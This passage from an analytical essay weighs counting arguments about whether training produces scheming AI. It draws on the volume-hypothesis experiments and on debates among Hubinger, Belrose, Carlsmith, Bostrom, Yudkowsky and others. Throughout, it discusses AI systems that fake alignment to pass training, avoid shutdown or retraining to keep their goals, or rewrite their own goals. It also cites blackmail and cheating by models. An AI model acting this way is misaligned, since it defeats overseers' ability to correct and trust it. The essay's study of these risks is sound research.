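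Randomly sampling a network would have taken far too long, because almost no random setting gets 10,000 digits right. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, which models random networks with infinitely wide layers. Details of training also made a small difference. A network trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps missed patterns that made up about a third of the probability under ordinary training.

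Experiments with finite networks and little data had found the opposite. In 2024, Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that networks from Guess & Check generalised worse than trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied image classifiers in which each weight is 1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

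To estimate how many of these fit the data, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics. It changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. It favours moves towards combinations that seem rare, until it visits all of them about equally often. The size of the correction needed for each combination shows how common that combination is.

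This table gives the smallest network's results on sorting images into ten classes. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

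With 30 images, gradient descent was far more accurate, so it must have been finding unusual settings. The gap shrank as the data grew, as it did in most of the other cases. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulates.

The error rates show a less consistent pattern. On digits, random settings made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent still had a substantial advantage at 600 images, and these numbers don't clearly show that its advantage on digits was disappearing. Weights of 1 and −1 are also unlike those of an ordinary network.

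*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) suggests that the shape of the network matters too. It analyses a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together, and proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

Gradient descent can also have trouble learning functions that are easy to describe. The standard hard case is k-parity, in which the answer depends on whether an unknown group of k input bits contains an odd number of 1s. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) traces the difficulty to a theorem that learners limited to querying averages over the data need exponentially many queries to find the hardest parities. Gradient descent is similar because it follows the average slope of the error. The same paper cites work in which transformers preferred simple functions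 so strongly that researchers could construct noisy data sets on which the transformers failed.

There is very little direct evidence for language models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a trained language model with 31 million parameters. The estimate is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, though the method tends to underestimate such probabilities. A probability this small makes it impossible in practice to test the volume hypothesis on language models by sampling random weights, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, which compares only networks that fit the training data.

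One method starts at a trained network and measures how far the weights can move in various directions before the network's behaviour changes. Researchers applied it to two image classifiers, one of which they had poisoned to generalise badly. By the end of training, the region around the poisoned network was smaller than the region around the other, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had been larger for much of training.

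Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training reaches each setting with the same probability as random sampling, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a version in which the probability that training ends in a region is proportional to the region's size, but some settings within the region may be more likely than others. Their results are consistent with this version but don't prove it.

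### Functions or parameters: the 2024 exchange

Belrose and Pope used the addition example to argue that the reasoning behind the goal-counting argument would also imply that networks never generalise. Hubinger replied that their calculation failed because it counted functions. He said he had never believed in counting functions and usually had in mind long strings of bits that a machine runs as programs.

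His example was a set of points that lie on a straight line. A program could fit them with the line or memorise them, and a memorising program can do anything on other inputs. Comparing the many functions that memorise the points with the single function that is the line leaves out how many programs compute each function.

The machine described earlier reads 1,000-bit strings and ignores whatever follows the program. If a program for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 are free, so 2^900 strings compute the line. If a program that memorises the points takes 600 bits and another 200 bits specify what it does elsewhere, there are 2^200 memorising functions. Each leaves 200 bits free and is therefore computed by 2^200 strings, for a total of 2^400. The line is therefore computed by 2^500 times as many strings as all the memorising functions together.

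Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay had blamed the same mistake, counting functions instead of parameter settings. He thought the published version had weakened the argument by attacking indifference in general. He also doubted that Hubinger's arguments had always been about parameters. Hubinger had said in a talk that there is only one "saint", meaning a model aligned in the intended way. Turner objected that even if there is only one such function, many parameter settings compute it. Hubinger answered that the talk had presented the idea at a very high level.

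Hubinger was willing in principle to count over a network's actual parameters, but thought nobody understood parameter space well enough to do it effectively. Turner said this was basically his own position, and asked how Hubinger could then make such an argument. Hubinger answered that he used the most realistic substitute he could reason about, such as a measure that favours small circuits or fast programs.

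Belrose went further and rejected indifference of any kind, not just over functions. She thinks the right measure is the distribution from which developers draw the starting parameters. She wouldn't call its use a counting argument, because it relies on a fact about how people build networks rather than on ignorance. On this view, the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than saints is empirical and could easily be false.

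Belrose suggested Gaussian processes as a realistic model, with corrections for the effects of training. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to get from such low-level mathematics to a property like deception. Belrose asked him to produce an argument that did so, since she had never seen one.

In the experiments, functions that fit the training data can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, which supports what all three agreed on. The experiments also give Hubinger's substitutes some support, since the networks that generalise are biased towards simple functions. But they measure the complexity of truth tables with 128 rows or of labels for at most 1,000 images, and none of them estimates what share of a language model's parameter settings would make it a schemer. Scherlis and Belrose hope that methods like theirs will eventually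 help detect scheming, but they tested only image classifiers and a small language model.

### When counting and simplicity coincide

Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, later argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A list of possible goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is far longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", but the text "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after the shorter text and reads its goal from whatever bits come next will get a random goal.

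Suppose there are 2^20 words, or about a million, each with a 20-bit code, and the instruction to pursue the goal named by the next 20 bits takes 80 bits. A random string begins with this instruction with probability 2^−80, and with the instruction followed by the code for "helpfulness" with probability 2^−100. Counting one good word in a million gives the same odds as finding that the good goal needs 20 more bits, because each extra bit halves the number of matching strings.

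In Hubinger's example of the line, the machine ignores the spare bits, so all the strings add weight to a single function. Byrnes's program reads its spare bits, which spreads the weight over a million goals and makes "aardvark" no more probable than "helpfulness". The wrong goals are more probable than the right one only when counted together, and only if training doesn't eliminate most of them. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable system could pass training with almost any goal, because giving the right answers would serve that goal.

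He allowed for two exceptions. A measure that favours fast programs would count against deception, perhaps only slightly, because keeping track of both the truth and a story takes extra computation. And if there were other reasons to think a system couldn't scheme at all, he would agree that counting its possible goals gave negligible evidence of danger.

Counting and simplicity are exactly equivalent for random strings. In a network, the bits that specify a goal would stay random only if they did not affect the training error. Gradient descent adjusts any parameter that does affect it, so a goal that influenced behaviour before the system could scheme would not be random.

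## Claims that most possible goals are bad, tested premise by premise

The goal-counting argument has three premises: the space of possible goals is vast, only a tiny part of it contains goals that people could live with, and training does not strongly favour that part. If all three are true, a trained system will probably have a bad goal.

Few writers state the argument this bluntly, and the best-known texts defend different premises. Shannon's count is relevant mainly to the first premise, and how relevant it is depends on which space a writer means.

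### The space is vast

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage Gyges quotes, that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, because it would be unlikely to end up by chance with a preference for a diverse civilisation of sentient beings. Shannon's count undercuts this example if "randomly generated" means drawn uniformly from all functions. No real network could store a typical function of 100 yes-or-no features, so the behaviour of a system that did store one is weak evidence about real networks. This objection does not apply if the random process produces something short, such as a list of 100 weights.

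Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the space of minds doesn't have this problem, because it considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. He wrote that a claim that all these minds have some property has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has it has as many chances to be true. A page on the forum LessWrong, which Gyges also quotes, makes the same point with a million bits. A network with only 62,500 parameters of 16 bits each has that many bits, so Shannon's count is no objection to a space of that size.

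The claim that some possible mind has a particular goal can be false even if the number of possible minds is enormous. A threshold neuron with two inputs and three 16-bit parameters has 2^48 settings, or about 280 trillion, and none of them computes XOR, because the same short argument rules out every setting. To establish that some possible mind has a particular goal, someone has to describe such a mind or give another reason to think it possible.

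In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky doesn't assign a probability to anything developers might build. He concludes that people should resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about possibility, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He cautioned that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would need a lot of memory and might also need processing power to connect them to the system's decisions.

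Shannon's count makes the caveat more precise. Taken literally, "any final goal" would include goals that assign an arbitrary verdict to each of the 2^100 outcomes, which no buildable system could store, however intelligent. A larger system can hold more complicated goals than a smaller one, so intelligence and goals aren't completely independent. But almost any system has room for a simple goal, and the count doesn't rule out any of Bostrom's examples, which are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi and making as many paperclips as possible.

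He also noted that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. The thesis can refute the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would have to be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely an unkind one is.

### Acceptable goals are rare

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. It explains why even a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might be dangerous. A system whose goal is to make paperclips will usually make more of them if it keeps running and keeps that goal. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, and so does a system whose goal is to calculate pi.

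Alex Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in 2021 by proving that, in certain environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. The highest reward belongs to "off" in six of them and to one of the other outcomes in 18, so the best policy is to stay on in three cases out of four, whatever the four rewards are. The theorems generalise this shuffling of rewards among outcomes, so they don't need to assume that every reward function is equally likely, but they do need the shuffled versions to count equally.

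The ratio in this result can also hold among goals that fit easily in a network, even though Shannon's count excludes almost all reward functions when there are many outcomes. With 2^100 outcomes, specifying how the rewards are shuffled takes about 10^32 bits, so a network could hold almost none of the reward functions that the result counts. But suppose an agent ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of their 100 features, where each weight is a nonzero whole number from −127 to 127. Each of these goals takes at most 800 bits. The best outcome has exactly the features with positive weights, so each of the 2^100 patterns of signs has a different best outcome. If "off" is one particular combination of features, it is the best outcome for just one pattern in 2^100, which is exactly its share among all reward functions with no ties.

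The ratio is much less stable when the description of the outcomes changes. Suppose "people can still switch the agent off" is one of the 100 features rather than a complete outcome. Half of all the patterns give that feature a positive weight, so half of these goals favour it, even though the agent's options may be the same in both descriptions. Bertrand's chord illustrates this problem with the principle of indifference, and a limit on capacity doesn't solve it.

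Turner now considers the theorems poor evidence about AI. He has called the counting arguments in two of his papers irrelevant, and he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the subject. He had accepted that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring their actions, produces systems that seek reward, but he came to think that a reward mainly controls how strongly training adjusts a network's parameters. If so, a result about the best policies for most reward functions doesn't describe what training produces.

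Hubinger disagreed in the 2024 exchange. He thought instrumental convergence was meaningful evidence of doom, and that there was a valid counting argument for doom if it counted algorithms instead of functions. Turner's theorems still give a reason why very different goals could lead to the same dangerous behaviour, but they don't supply the weighting needed to turn this into a probability for trained networks.

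### Training does not strongly favour them

In the 2022 talk posted by evhub, Hubinger describes training a network to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then swapping the colours. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, so counting the rules would give them even odds. In the experiment he describes, the network always sorts by colour.

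Carlsmith allows for this kind of selection, accepting that training will narrow the possibilities to models that score well and counting only those. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. A model that isn't a schemer has to want the coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because scoring well now may help it get any of these later.

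From here the *strict counting argument* concludes that training will probably produce a schemer, because there are more of them. Carlsmith isn't convinced by this step. It would work if training were equally likely to select any individual model, but training might select for one whole class over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because they like the food better. Carlsmith also compares the mistake to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

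He supposes, for example, that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the space of goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the difference, and a very large training run might have more than a million.

The comparison with Shannon's argument is a little too comforting. A step of training can remove schemers only if they differ from other models in a way that affects training, and a successful schemer gives the answers that training rewards. Carlsmith's main candidate for such a difference is the extra reasoning a schemer must do to work out that good performance serves its real goal and to watch for a chance to act on that goal. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any benefit from having a simpler goal. Also, a model can't scheme before it understands that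 it is in training, so during that period training penalises a schemer-like goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward.

Carlsmith is swayed by one version, the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility that it produces a schemer deserves substantial weight. He wouldn't reason this way about a model that scores well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that requires a very particular goal. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal. In 2023 he put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than humans, understood its situation, and had gone through ordinary training on long, varied tasks.

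Shannon's count doesn't refute either version, because neither depends on goals too large for a network to express. "Paperclips for all time" is a short goal, and Carlsmith notes that a real computer has a finite number of parameter settings, which could literally be counted.

Belrose and Pope answered the hazy version with the same parallel to generalisation as the strict one. Carlsmith replied that he had no strong reason to think training favoured goals that don't lead to scheming. The parallel does show that "many ways" can be a very bad guide to what training produces. But researchers have measured how often networks generalise, and they have no comparable measurement for capable models that could scheme without being caught.

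Carlsmith also reports a variant by Mark Xu that counts objectives instead of models. A capable system pursues many things, most of them as means to something else. If every model had one final goal and 99 intermediate ones, and each objective made up the same share of final goals as of intermediate ones, a model seen pursuing some objective would have a 99% chance of pursuing it only as a means. However, training selects directly for scoring well in training, so that objective could be a final goal much more often than the average objective is.

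Yudkowsky and Soares reach the most confident conclusion, writing in their 2025 book that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote this along with a passage about current chatbots. According to that passage, many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and most of them turn out badly when an AI pursues them hard. The passage concerns goals that already fit friendly behaviour, so Shannon's count doesn't apply to it.

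Barnett and colleagues reply that when a coworker brings cookies to the office, nobody worries about a plan to poison everyone, because there is no specific evidence of one. This is so even though one could say that most possible goals involving shared cookies aren't generous. They think the same about AI systems, which millions of people use every day in situations that never appeared in training.

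We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about colleagues, including how they behave when they could do serious harm and go unpunished. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is no such record for AI. They say an AI's good behaviour before it can overpower people is weak evidence of what it will do once it can, and by then it will be too late to correct it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period when AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can find and fix problems. Counting possible goals can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how useful earlier systems are as evidence about later ones.

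The book's claim also rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and nobody could easily have predicted from this that they would like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately. People learn much of what they value during their lives. Barnett and colleagues think training resembles this learning more than it resembles evolution, so the goals it produces should be easier to predict.

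How predictable the goals produced by training are is partly an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. In his talk, Hubinger cites some support for this: copies of the language model BERT that received the same further training generalised very differently on other tasks. But he leaned slightly towards the view that similar training runs reach the same result. Zack Davis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, has pointed to further evidence of regularity. Researchers can often connect the results of separate training runs by a continuous path of networks that all perform well, and models trained on different data can end up with compatible internal representations. These findings make random goals less plausible, but they don't show that the goals training regularly produces are good.

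### Whether a smaller space is safer

Belrose questioned whether a vast space of bad goals is relevant, given that networks have a fixed size. Limited capacity reduces the number of goals a network can have, but it doesn't determine what share of the remaining goals is good, so it doesn't show that a network is unlikely to have an alien goal.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible goals, of which 10 are acceptable, and a network can express only 1,000 of them.

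| Acceptable goals the network can express | Share of its goals that are acceptable |
|---|---|
| All 10 | 1 in 100 |
| One | 1 in 1,000 |
| None | 0 |

In the full space, 1 in 100,000 goals is acceptable. A network limited to 1,000 goals could express all 10 acceptable ones, which would make their share a thousand times larger, or it could express none. If its 1,000 goals were a random sample of the full space, the chance that they included none of the 10 would be 99%, and the chance that they included all 10 would be about one in 10^30.

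A tight limit on a network's capacity removes goals that take many bits to specify and keeps those that take few, so the goals a real architecture can express aren't a random sample of all possible goals. How the limit changes the share of goals that are acceptable depends on whether acceptable goals are simple.

Many bad goals are very simple. Specifying a goal of maximizing or minimizing one of 100 features takes eight bits, seven to name the feature and one for the direction. A detailed account of human values might take far more. If it needed a separate weight for every combination of up to nine features, it would not fit in the trillion-parameter network. Reducing the network's size would then exclude this account of human values long before it excluded the goal of maximizing paperclips. Bostrom likewise thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like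 values.

He also describes how an agent could simplify its goal after training to save storage. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself, and part of its utility function applies only in situations that will almost certainly never arise. If storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth, the agent has a reason to delete it. It might delete a rule about how to treat people in some rare emergency, for example, but keep its central goal of making paperclips.

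The best answer to this worry is that a goal can point to a concept the network already has. Carlsmith expects both schemers and other models to need a detailed concept of human values. Gyges makes the related point that every successful approach to AI so far has needed enormous amounts of data, most of it from people, and that a developer who wanted to keep human values out would have to start by excluding all language.

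This reply removes most of the disadvantage of complicated goals, but a pointer to "paperclips" can be as short as a pointer to "honesty". If ten of a network's 10,000 concepts would make acceptable goals, the share is 1 in 1,000, and training must still select one of the ten.

A network's goals can only refer to concepts it has learned, which may make those goals less alien. Barnett and colleagues argue that misbehaviour such as blackmail, antisemitism and cheating, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien drives, is distinctly human. One reader replied that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous. People's preferences conflict, and a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

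### What counting adds once goals have weights

After the book appeared, Davis and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued about whether a counting argument is still a counting argument once it gives some goals more weight than others.

Davis took the phrase to mean that almost all things are wrong, so whatever one picks will almost certainly be wrong. This reasoning works for a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, however, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone who has seen the flips can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. If guesses from 0 to 1 in steps of a thousandth all started out equally likely, the roughly 6% between 0.57 and 0.63 would have about 95% of the probability after the flips. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads is more than 500 million times as likely as a fair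 coin to produce that exact sequence. Davis asked what the counting adds if simplicity or evidence determines how probable each option is.

Habryka replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability. He wasn't attached to the name. He claimed that under every measure that seems reasonable and can be defined reasonably well, AI systems turn out to care about things other than human values.

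The arithmetic partly supports both of them. Suppose there is one good goal and a million bad ones, and each bad goal has 2^−k times the weight of the good one.

| Penalty on each bad goal, k bits | Total weight of bad goals, if the good goal has weight 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | about 977 |
| 20 | about 0.95 |
| 30 | about 0.0009 |

Counting contributes something, because a million alternatives can offset a penalty of nearly 20 bits on each. But the answer changes by a factor of a billion between the first row and the last, and we can't know which row applies without information about k. Nobody has calculated this penalty for goals in real networks.

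Davis then turned to a video game experiment in which a system learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system ran to the right and ignored it. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. In principle, the system could have learned any of astronomically many bizarre rules that matched the altered levels and failed elsewhere, but those rules appear to be more complicated than "go to the coin".

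Habryka held that networks generalising as he wanted were still vastly outweighed, even when he weighted the possibilities by any plausible model of what networks tend to learn. Davis thought an argument that training never produces what people want proves too much. He asked why it didn't rule out everything that already works, including image classifiers and speech synthesis. Language models can also follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training was in English.

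Hubinger's talk, which uses the same game, suggests the best reply on Habryka's behalf. If developers vary the training levels enough, a capable system will eventually understand that they want the coin. But an aligned system and a schemer would both understand this, and both would fetch the coin for different reasons. Moving the coin around can't distinguish between them, because it only removes rules that give wrong answers in some training levels.

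That reply works only for systems that can scheme. Small game-playing networks and image classifiers can't, so their successes are weak evidence against Habryka's claim about more capable systems. They do count against the broader claim that training fails merely because many rules fit the data. Shannon's count doesn't refute Habryka's weighted version, which can give zero weight to goals that a network can't express. That version still needs an estimate of the weights, and in the exchange Habryka asserted the result without calculating it.

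### Gyges's comparison with creationism

In his 2026 critique, Gyges compares the goal-counting argument to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible protein sequences, find that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have produced one that does. They wrongly treat evolution as a random draw. Mutations are random, but selection keeps the useful ones, and working proteins are often similar to each other.

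Gyges's example is the pair of proteins that let people see red and green. Each is a chain of 364 amino acids of 20 possible kinds, which allows about 10^473 different chains. Evolution didn't have to search them all to turn one protein into the other, because the two differ in only about 15 places. Gyges argues that developers similarly start from human data and existing models and look for something nearby.

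Gyges finds the same error in an argument that human-like AI is impossible. In a 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues observe that a 15-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, and claim to prove that no system could learn human-like behaviour from data. Gyges points out that the same reasoning would rule out the autocorrect on a phone. Shannon's count helps explain the error. About 897 bits are enough to label 10^270 situations, and nearly all functions of 897 bits are patternless tables that no network could hold or learn, but sensible conversation isn't one of them.

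His criticism is strongest against anyone who treats a trained system as a random draw from all possible minds or utility functions, as Yudkowsky's 2013 phrase suggests. He believes this intuition underlies the whole case for inevitable doom, and he argues that a phrase like "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two spaces. He says that when challenged, supporters retreat to the weaker claim that a dangerous AI is possible.

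That isn't fair to all the versions. The 2008 essay is about what is possible, and it warns against generalising in either direction. Yudkowsky and Soares also base their pessimism on an analogy with evolution, not just on the size of the space. The analogy may be poor, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but it is a claim about how training works. Carlsmith's argument differs from the creationist one because it counts only the models that selection would keep. A creationist making an argument of the same form would have to accept that evolution finds working proteins and then ask which of them it finds.

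Gyges's point about structure also leaves open whether training leads toward good or harmful goals. The space of trainable systems has a structure, and developers start from human data, but harmful goals could be close to existing models too. He accepts that AI isn't inherently safe, that human data contains values that are bad for people, and that incautious developers could cause a disaster. But he thinks a step from one system to the next goes very wrong only if researchers have badly misjudged how far they have moved or how well they understand the systems they already have.
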